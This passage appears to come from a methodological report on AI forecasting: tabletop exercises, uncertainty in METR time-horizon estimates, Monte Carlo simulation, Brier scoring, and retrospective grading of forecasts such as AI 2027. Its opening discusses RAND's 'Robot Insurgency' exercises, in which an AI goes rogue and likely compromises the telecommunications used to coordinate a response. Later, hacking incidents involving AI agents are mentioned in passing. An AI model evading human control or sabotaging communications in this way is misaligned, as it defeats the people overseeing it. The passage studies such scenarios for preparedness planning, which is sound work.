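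An exercise can usefully reveal an overlooked problem even if only one participant or one session raises it. In one of the four "Robot Insurgency" sessions, participants pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications that everyone planned to use to coordinate the response. Exercises can also reveal conflicting assumptions, such as the disagreement over whether the first country to build AGI would keep its lead.

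Games can't show how likely an outcome is in the real world. Suppose the choice to delay came up in 40 independent games and no team took it. The rate of delay in further games of the same kind would probably be below about 7 per cent, but this estimate applies only to similar players under the same rules. A real company has shareholders, lawyers and regulators, and its managers have more than a few minutes to decide.

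The choice of players matters too. Participants in Intelligence Rising were mostly from Europe and North America, and many already worked on AI or were training to do so. When they played the Chinese government, they tended to portray it as careful about AI safety, which is evidence of how these players imagine China rather than of what China would do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that confident role-play may not be accurate. They found that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

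RAND's groups also varied. About two thirds of the "Robot Insurgency" participants were analysts rather than current or former officials, and in one session nine of the 12 were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the options between sessions, so the sessions were not exact repetitions. Participants also listed missing capabilities, but people in an exercise can ask for capabilities without paying for them, so the lists don't show which one a government should buy first.

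In both projects, the organisers also decided much of what could happen. RAND's designers made the AI go rogue in every "Robot Insurgency" session. The three Intelligence Rising facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the study. They set technical progress to be faster than they expected, partly to convince players that progress could be that fast. When writing the study, they relied heavily on memory because they had completed report forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

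The organisers admit many of these limits. In the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a co-author who was not a facilitator led the analysis, and the three facilitators each listed their conclusions separately before comparing them. The separate lists guard against one facilitator dominating the others, but not against assumptions that all three share. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that the players' knowledge of AI made the games more realistic. They also want other teams to build their own games so that people can compare the results, which would be a better check than the separate lists.

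In October 2025, after 52 sessions on nine scenarios, RAND's Rich Girven wrote that the exercises were meant to improve preparedness, not to predict what will happen. This is a fair defence of using exercises to find gaps in a government's plans, but their results can still be used in forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues used exercises to write *AI 2027*, so if a later game based on that story ends the same way, it provides little independent support for the forecast.

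RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. More sessions reduce the chance of missing an important option, but they don't make the invented crisis more probable. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat "Robot Insurgency" with changes, such as giving participants a way to trace the attack quickly. If they randomly assigned groups to the old and new versions, they could test whether that capability changes people's decisions. They would need many sessions, because people in the same room influence one another, so each group counts as little more than one observation.

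## Assessing and stating uncertainty

Officials need to know how far to trust the forecasts and scenarios they plan with. A margin of error is not enough on its own, because forecasts go wrong for several reasons and more data helps with only some of them.

### Four sources of uncertainty

The forecast of when an AI model will reach a time horizon of 40 hours started from METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. With a doubling time of 131 days, it gave 381 days.

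| Source of uncertainty | Question in this forecast | Methods that help |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Was the starting horizon really 320 minutes? | More tasks, repeated runs, a second set of tasks |
| Parameters | How long does one doubling take? | Confidence intervals, sensitivity analysis, Monte Carlo simulation |
| Structure of the model | Does the horizon grow exponentially at all? | Rival models, checked on data that nobody used to fit them |
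| Unlisted factors | What has nobody on the team thought of? | Horizon scanning, outside reviewers, exercises |

Measurement error is large near the top of METR's test. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as 5 to 66 hours. The 40-hour target lies inside that interval, so the model may already have reached it in February 2026. The estimate also depends on which tasks are included. When METR (2026) left out the 34 public tasks, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven.

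Corrections can change an estimate in opposite directions. METR roughly estimates that removing errors in its human times could lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 per cent. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its human times, raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Making only one of these corrections may therefore make an estimate less accurate.

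METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling tasks from its own suite, so they don't show how the estimates would change with a different kind of task. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to another set of tasks and estimates GPT-5's time horizon at 14.5 hours, with an interval of 8.6 to 24.1. METR's interval for the same model is about two to eight hours, so the two don't overlap. The estimated doubling times are much closer, at 4.8 and 4.3 months.

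The structure of a statistical model can produce stranger errors. In one test, METR counted Opus 4.6 as succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved on its real performance, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve and move its 50 per cent point to longer tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent and raised their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent.

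METR compared the curves by fitting each one with one family of tasks left out, checking its predictions for that family, and repeating this for every family. A logistic curve with the same slope for all AI models predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian found the same in a separate check, where this version beat METR's standard one on 11 of 12 measures.

Such checks work only within the range of the data. METR reports that exponential growth fits the years up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It has seen no sign of growth levelling off, but a curve that later levels off looks exponential at first. Small changes in the early data can also lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the measurements can't show which path AI progress is following.

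Forecasters can't put an interval on a factor that nobody has listed. For example, the fitted line of January 2026 has no term for a voluntary slowdown. Later that year, after several hacking incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for such a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Once someone has named such a factor, the team can write a scenario about it or build it into the model.

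### Changing one input at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input, keeps the rest at their base values and records how far the result moves. The base case here is 381 days:

131 × log₂(2,400 / 320) ≈ 381

| Input changed | Values tried | Days to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Required success rate | 80% instead of 50% | about 848 |
| Trend window | Since 2024, or since 2019 | 259 to 571 |
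| Starting horizon | 729 or 170 minutes (METR's 95% interval) | about 225 to 500 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 107 or 161 days (METR's 95% interval) | 311 to 468 |

The figure of 848 days combines results from two test suites. The 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 comes from METR's older suite of 170 tasks, while the doubling time comes from the newer suite of 228. At 50 per cent success, the older suite gave a horizon of 289 minutes instead of 320, which would add only 19 days to the base case. Using the older suite throughout, with its doubling time of 165 days, gives about 505 days at 50 per cent success and 1,070 at 80 per cent. In both calculations, requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 more than doubles the wait. The 27-minute figure is probably somewhat too low, because a curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March had lowered its 80 per cent horizons. The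 calculation also assumes that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons double equally fast, and METR finds very similar trends for the two.

The largest change in the table comes from the definition of success. No experiment can settle that definition, so the client has to say how reliable an AI model must be to matter to the decision. The choice of trend window depends on why growth sped up in 2024 and whether the cause will last. Better tests can reduce the uncertainty about the starting horizon. For example, when METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

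This ranking depends on the values the team tries. Without the window that starts in 2019, the second row would run only from 259 to 381 days, and the starting horizon would matter more. The table also omits the difference between a test and real work. Naam estimates that, at 80 per cent success, horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's own research tasks. If the client cares about real research and that gap stays constant, the target is five doublings, or about 660 days, further away.

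Varying one input at a time also doesn't show what happens when several are wrong together. At 50 per cent success, all the results in the table fall between 225 and 571 days. But a starting horizon of 729 minutes with the fastest trend gives 153 days, and one of 170 minutes with the slowest gives about 750. One input can also change the effect of another. Shortening the doubling time from 131 days to 89 reduces the result by 122 days at 50 per cent success but by 272 at 80 per cent, because the higher success rate requires more doublings.

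### Monte Carlo simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation varies all the uncertain inputs at once, drawing each value at random from a stated distribution. For the 40-hour forecast, it could work like this:

1. Draw a starting horizon from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 95 per cent of the curve between 170 and 729 minutes.
2. Pick one of the three trend windows, each with a chance of one in three, and use its doubling time.
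3. Calculate the number of days to 40 hours.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results.

The median result is about 360 days, and 95 per cent of the results lie between roughly 175 and 695 days. Counted from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, that range runs from May 2026 to October 2027. The client chooses the required success rate, so the simulation does not draw it at random. The team should run the simulation separately for 50 and 80 per cent.

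A simulation also shows how likely the results are, which the table of single changes can't do. About 55 per cent of the runs reach 40 hours within the base case of 381 days. But the team used its own judgement in giving the three windows equal chances. With weights of 50 per cent for the window since 2024, 30 per cent for the one since 2023 and 20 per cent for the one since 2019, the share rises to 69 per cent. The report should therefore print the weights next to the result.

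The draws above treat the starting horizon and the doubling time as unrelated, but both depend on Opus 4.5, which supplies the starting horizon and is also the last point on the trend line. If METR overestimated its horizon, the fitted growth is probably too fast as well, and both errors make the forecast date too early. If the team uses only the window since 2023 and draws the doubling time independently from that window's interval of 107 to 161 days, 95 per cent of the results fall between about 220 and 530 days. If a longer starting horizon always went with a shorter doubling time, the range would widen to between 184 and 615 days.

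More runs make these percentages more stable but do not correct an error in the model's structure, because every run uses the same exponential formula. The AI Futures model, for example, assigned a probability below 4 per cent to the acceleration that its developers inferred less than three months later.

### Why detail lowers probability

Imagine a scenario in which computer science research jobs fall by 20 per cent by 2032. In this story, AI learns to complete two-week projects alone, its price falls far enough for universities, funders allow its use, universities cut posts instead of doing more research, and no new kinds of research job make up for the loss. If each step has an 80 per cent chance and the steps are independent, the whole story has a much lower one:

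0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Real steps often share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that investment in AI stays high. If it does, each step has a 95 per cent chance, and if it doesn't, each has 65 per cent. The average for any one step is still 80 per cent, but the chance of all five rises to 44 per cent:

0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.44

If the five steps always occurred or failed together, the probability of the whole story would be 80 per cent. It can also fall below 33 per cent, because one step may make another less likely. For instance, cheap AI might lead universities to take on more research and keep their staff. In the extreme case, exactly one of the five steps always fails, and the whole story has no chance of happening even though each step still has an 80 per cent chance.

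Researchers can avoid this problem by asking experts for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all the steps happen, however the steps are related. In the investment example, the probability would rise from 80 per cent for the first step to about 90 per cent for the fifth, because each success makes it more likely that investment has stayed high.

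An outcome can be probable even if one story leading to it is improbable. Research jobs might also fall because companies hire away the professors and universities close their groups. If this second story also had a 33 per cent chance and was independent of the first, the chance of at least one of them happening would be 55 per cent.

### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

The Government Office for Science leaves the likelihood of its scenarios out of scope. The best argument for this is that the office doesn't define them as rival outcomes whose chances add up to 100 per cent. The real future will contain elements of each scenario and may move from one into another. Anyone who gave "Slow Burn" a 30 per cent chance would have to say how much of the story has to come true. If all of it must, the chance is close to zero. Departments given probabilities might also ignore the least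 likely scenario, which could be the one they are least prepared for.

Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to military contingency planning. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, or an attack like the one on 11 September 2001, even if they think it unlikely. They choose events that are plausible, would have serious consequences and require preparation, without waiting for agreement on the odds. Sarma and colleagues also warn against planning for comfortable futures because they seem probable.

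Forecasters can reply that planners who don't assign probabilities to their scenarios are still using probabilities without stating them. No ministry can prepare for every plausible event, so it has to judge which ones are likely enough to spend money on. Two officials who call a scenario plausible may mean 2 per cent and 40 per cent, and they would spend very different amounts preparing for it. A scenario without a probability also can't turn out to be wrong, so its writers have less chance to learn from their mistakes.

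Stating a probability makes disagreement between forecasters clear. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50 per cent, though not far under. He says that the AI Futures Project considers this more likely, and he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. Still, his planning advice is close to that of the scenario writers. He rejects any plan that would take until after 2027, and any plan that fails if the crucial events come later.

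The forecasters have the better argument about events, which can be given probabilities, but the British office is more persuasive that stories should not be. The office's framework could accommodate both views. It groups the five scenarios by what AI can do in 2030: outperform humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, match most humans at most of them, or outperform experts at virtually all of them. If the boundaries between these levels were sharper, only one level could be true, so experts could give each a probability without giving one to any of the five stories.

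Conditional probabilities then connect these trajectories to the client's problem. Suppose labour economists put the chance of heavy job losses at 5 per cent if progress slows, 30 per cent if it continues and 80 per cent if it takes off. An official who gives the three trajectories chances of 50, 40 and 10 per cent gets 22.5 per cent overall:

0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.1 × 80 = 22.5

A colleague who gives the three trajectories probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 per cent gets an overall probability of 40 per cent. The two colleagues accept the same economics and disagree only about AI progress, so the ministry knows what to monitor. If nobody will assign probabilities to the trajectories, the economists' three figures are still useful on their own.

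A probability range can be enough. If an official would make the same choice at 10 per cent and at 30, the team does not need to argue about the exact figure. If the choice would change at 20 per cent, the team should concentrate on whether the probability is above or below that.

### How to report uncertainty

A report should state an interval's percentage and the kinds of error it includes. The Indian Express quotes METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's overall judgement of the speed-up as about two, with a range of 1.3 to 3. The narrower range is calculated from the scores, while the wider one also reflects METR's judgement of the other evidence, so a report should print both and label each.

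Summaries of measurements often omit the uncertainty interval. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), which describes the October 2025 update to the first *International AI Safety Report*, reports that the length of task AI systems could complete had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours. It gives the success rate, 50 per cent, which many summaries leave out, but not the interval. METR's interval for GPT-5 at the time ran from 68 to 281 minutes, so the true length could have been anywhere from just over one hour to nearly five hours.

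Words such as "likely" need an agreed meaning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66 per cent, while British intelligence analysts use it for roughly 55 to 75 per cent. The Government Office for Science writes that AI systems will "likely" operate even more autonomously by 2030, and readers used to different scales will interpret that differently. Bengio and colleagues call further improvement in AI more likely than a plateau, which commits them only to a chance above 50 per cent. "Could" is weaker, since it fits a chance of 1 per cent or 90 per cent. A team can avoid the problem by choosing about five terms, listing the probability range for each at the front of the report, and including the number wherever a decision depends on it.

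Forecasters need to state their confidence separately from the probability, because confidence describes the quality of the evidence, not the chance of the event. Someone can give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads with high confidence, and give AGI by 2040 the same chance with very low confidence. New evidence should hardly change the first figure but might change the second a lot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) helps readers judge confidence by disclosing Anthropic's redactions and warning that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have good reason to hold the estimate of a twofold speed-up with less confidence than METR does.

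A report should show disagreement instead of giving only an average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does this well for the pilot study on faster AI progress, giving separate medians for the AI forecasting experts (20 per cent) and the superforecasters (8 per cent), along with the superforecasters' answer to the conditional question. An average of 14 per cent would have hidden both the gap and its likely cause. Sarma and colleagues advise stating whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values, since only some of these disagreements will shrink as evidence comes in.

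Applied to the 40-hour forecast, these rules might give the following statement. The dissenting view is invented.

> As of January 2026, there is about a 50 per cent chance that an AI model will reach a 40-hour time horizon, at 50 per cent success, by mid-November 2026. The 95 per cent range runs from May 2026 to October 2027. This range accounts for error in the starting horizon and the choice between three trend windows, but assumes exponential growth and no deliberate slowdown. Confidence is low, because METR timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. At 80 per cent success, the central date is more than a year later. One of the four team members expects a shortage of computing power to slow growth and puts the chance of meeting the mid-November date at 25 per cent.

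## Checking forecasts against what happened

One outcome can't show whether 50 per cent was the right probability that an AI model would reach a 40-hour time horizon by mid-November 2026. Judging forecasters requires scoring many of their forecasts and comparing the scores with those of a simple rule.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

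Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. If the event happens, two forecasters might score as follows:

- a forecast of 20 per cent: (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64
- a forecast of 60 per cent: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16

Squaring the difference gives people a reason to state what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, the score to expect on average is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

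If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but states *p*, their expected Brier score, where lower is better, is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Only the last term depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 60 per cent and says so can expect a score of 0.24, while someone with the same belief who says 90 per cent can expect 0.33.

The Brier score hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities. If a disaster happens, a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.98 and a forecast of 0.01 per cent scores almost exactly 1. The logarithmic score, −ln *p* for an event that happens, gives 4.6 and 9.2, so it suits studies of rare disasters better.

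To check calibration, a team groups the forecasts by stated probability and counts how many of the events in each group happened. This takes many forecasts, because small groups vary a lot by chance. Out of 20 independent events that each have a 60 per cent chance, 12 should happen on average, but anything from 8 to 16 would be unremarkable. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. If half the events in a set happen, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A better forecaster might say 80 per cent for half of the events and 20 per cent for the rest, be right about both frequencies, and score 0.16.

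The score also needs a baseline, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue". Someone who gives 20 rare disasters a 1 per cent chance each will get a superb score if none of them happens, but so will anyone else who says the same. A common way to express the comparison is:

skill = 1 − forecaster's score / baseline's score

If the baseline is a forecast of 50 per cent every time, the better forecaster has a skill score of 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 0.36. A score of zero means the forecaster did only as well as the baseline, and a negative score means the forecaster did worse.

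### The older record

Forecasts of AGI can't yet be scored against outcomes. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2015), Armstrong and Sotala instead compared 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive. According to Sarma and colleagues, they found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed. This is a good reason not to trust a date just because an expert gave it, but it doesn't show that current forecasts are wrong. The researchers also had to interpret many of the predictions, because most early ones were informal and vague.

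Forecasts of test scores are easier to check. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI benchmark results from Hypermind, a forecasting company. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares them with the published results. For June 2022, the forecasters expected about 13 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 57 per cent on MMLU. The best models scored about 50 per cent on MATH and 68 per cent on MMLU. But progress was slower than forecast on a test of how well image recognition resists deliberate interference.

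*An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) is a retrospective study of forecasts about technology in general. It examined nine attributes of published forecasts and found that only the method and the time span made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

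*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports more encouraging results for long-range forecasts. Experts used open literature to assess predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They rated overall accuracy as quite high, and much higher for information technology than for technology with physical effects, such as weapons. However, assessors can be more generous when a forecast is loosely worded, so their ratings aren't comparable with Brier scores.

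Researchers can sometimes check a forecasting model's inputs long before its target date. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model. Cotra came close on developers' spending and the price of computation. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, and Alexander puts the real figure at 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about an easy image recognition task, where later progress was slower than on the hardest problems. She had also said that she was less sure of the rate of algorithmic progress than of any other input.

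### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the answers to the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

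Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

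Treating each Olympiad figure as a yes-or-no forecast gives the experts a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95. Both scores are very poor, since a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

The experts may have done better on AI partly because they were more optimistic about technology in general, and not necessarily because they understood AI better. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, where that made them less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median forecast was 60 times the actual amount and the superforecasters' was 32 times.

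Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual participants did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which helps both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

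In this tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk. Identifying the best short-range forecasters would therefore have given a client little help in choosing between optimists and pessimists about the distant future.

The same difficulty could affect the institute's newer expert panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60 per cent of them by 2030. The institute wants to find out who is most accurate on such questions and what those people believe about other topics. It has also asked the panel about near-term progress on METR's time horizons. Forecasts for the end of 2026 can't be scored yet, and they may be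 hard to score later because METR's original tasks can't measure the best models reliably.

### A survey that did better

Shortly before 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the coming year's AI progress, and 421 did. Most were recruited through social media and a newsletter. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

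| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
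| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On every benchmark, the median forecast was closer to the outcome than the starting value was. The margin was small on SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast missed by 7.1 points and a forecast of no change would have missed by 9.2.

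Some of this accuracy came from late information. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the record on FrontierMath from 2 to 24 per cent. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that people who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that o3 had already exceeded by the end of 2024. The outcome data are also incomplete, because the RE-Bench result came from only five of the seven tasks and nobody had tested some of the strongest models on them.

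The survey also included yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median chances were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is:

(0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.26

A forecaster who answered 50 per cent each time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but Epoch AI found from respondents' written reasons that many had underestimated how much AI could help non-experts create such threats. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI removed the category from its framework. Anyone who ties a question to a company's classification needs to say how the question will be resolved if the company changes that classification.

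### Grading AI 2027

Researchers can use a dated scenario to measure the speed of AI progress. The AI Futures Project compares actual progress along a scenario's path with the progress expected by that date. If a change predicted to take six months takes nine, progress is at 6/9, or 67 per cent, of the predicted pace.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that overall progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65 per cent of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. This figure weights categories such as computing power, revenue and benchmarks equally. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The project argues that computing power is a weaker indicator of AI capability than the other measures. This is a fair reason for weighting by category,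 which lowered the project's own grade, but it would be more convincing if the project had chosen the method before the results came in.

OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion in the AI 2027 scenario. Among the benchmarks, results fell furthest short of the scenario on SWE-benchVerified. The scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the project gives the actual best as 74.5 per cent. A forecast of no change would have been closer, missing by 2.5 points instead of 10.5.

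*Checking in on AI-2027* looked at the same prediction and found it remarkably close, citing 80 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 in August and 82 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. It probably used the scores Anthropic reported for runs with extra computation, whereas the AI Futures Project used the standard ones. Its later cut-off date also made the prediction look more accurate. A forecaster can prevent this sort of dispute by stating in advance which version of a score counts and on which day.

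The project's published curve for time horizons contained an error, and progress ran at 0.66 times the pace it predicted. Measured against a corrected version of the project's 2025 model, progress ran at 1.04 times the predicted pace. The published curve is the one to score because readers used it to make their plans, but the corrected curve is a better test of whether the model's reasoning was sound.

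After METR's trial found that AI tools had slowed developers down, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. In a reply to a reader, the project said that this arguably makes the grade unfairly harsh, since AI did improve during the year. It would be clearer to report the error in the starting level separately from the rate of growth.

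In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, with 75 as its summary figure. Since the previous estimate, it had dropped old predictions from the grading, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, so the poor SWE-bench result no longer counted. Some of the increase may therefore come from dropping those predictions. A grader who changes the method should publish the new result under both the old and new methods.

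The scenario's section on early 2026, about automated coding, held up well, but the project calls the mid-2026 section more of a miss. That section described the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, and there was no sign that this had happened. The biggest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which stayed flat in the chosen survey. The project suspects that it picked a poor measure, which may be true, but forecasters can say the same about most of their misses.

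The project calculates that its Automated Coder milestone would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75 per cent of the predicted pace, and in early 2028 at 60 per cent. This assumes that events follow the predicted path, only more slowly. Accurate early predictions are weak evidence about the scenario's most dramatic changes, which come later, when AI does most of the research.

### When forecasters mark their own work

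Forecasters in this field often grade their own predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its 2026 edition graded the previous year's ten predictions as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Publishing the misses is good practice, but the score depends heavily on what counts as a partial hit. Because the predictions carry no probabilities, the hit rate of 48 per cent can't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated. They could also raise it by choosing easier predictions.

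A prediction can turn out to be ambiguous even when it is graded carefully. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisits a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of news about AI proofs, the forecaster decided the prediction had failed, then looked more closely and found the case less clear.

Outsiders have begun to do some of the grading. One *AI 2027 tracker* uses AI agents to collect evidence for and against each prediction. Its author, who has no connection with the AI Futures Project, approves every change of status. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades an influential 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, states what evidence would change its verdicts. Outsiders can still be biased, but both projects make it easier to object to a particular grade.

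### Which way the errors run

Forecasters have erred in both directions. The tournament and Steinhardt's forecasts underestimated AI progress, while AI 2027 and the 2025 survey overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Advances in the same kind of model produced all four of the tournament's AI results, so they are weaker evidence that experts mostly underestimate AI than four independent surprises would be.

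Another reading is that AI does well on tests but changes the economy more slowly. Epoch AI quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who says models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. The small rise in public concern fits this reading, but revenue doesn't. The survey's respondents were unusually optimistic about AI, yet they expected only about half of the actual revenue. The starting value they saw was partly out of date, but that explains only some of the gap, since tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion in a year would still have given only $19.2 billion.

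Revenue forecasts have been too high too. *How did Leopold do* calls revenue the clearest miss in Aschenbrenner's essay. He predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the best figure at the time of grading was $60 billion. Revenue measures what customers pay, and a firm can pay for AI long before its own output rises, so we can't tell from either error how useful AI has been.

Test results and economic effects need separate forecasts, but the effects do not always lag behind expectations. Forecast errors depend on the question and on who answers it. A team that made every expert date five years earlier because experts had underestimated mathematics scores would be applying a correction from one kind of question to another. It would do better to look for the same group's record on similar questions and, if there isn't one, to widen its range in both directions.

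### Judging scenarios afterwards

Scenarios without probabilities have no Brier score, but a team can still check in three ways whether they turned out to be useful.

The easiest way to check a set of storylines is to see whether events stayed within its range, which works best for numbers. In "Plateau", CFG's slow storyline, the largest training run still grows 2.5-fold a year at first. In its February grading, the AI Futures Project guessed that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger run since GPT-4.5 in February 2025. If that is right, growth in 2025 was slower than in "Plateau", although the companies publish too little for outsiders to be sure. A miss like this should lead the team to re-examine its assumptions, in this case that progress requires ever larger single runs.

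An outcome within the scenarios' range is weak evidence for them if the range is very wide. A set that allows unemployment to be anywhere between 2 and 40 per cent will almost certainly contain the outcome but be of little use to a ministry. Each factor can also stay within its range while the combination matches none of the scenarios, as fast progress with slow adoption would in the 2026 British set.

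Next, the team can check each indicator by recording when it crossed its threshold, whether the expected change followed, and how much time was left to act. Suppose a labour ministry's redundancy trigger fires three times in six years and lasting job losses follow only once. Two false alarms may be acceptable if each leads only to a short review, but not if each leads to a new benefit system.

Finally, the team can ask whether the scenarios changed a decision. Officials tend to believe afterwards that they had expected what happened, so the team needs a dated note, written before they read the study, of what they intended to do. If the plan did not change, the study may have confirmed a good plan or had no effect, and interviews can help to tell which. The outcome alone is a poor test of a decision, because a ministry that prepared for mass unemployment that never came may still have been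 right to prepare.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

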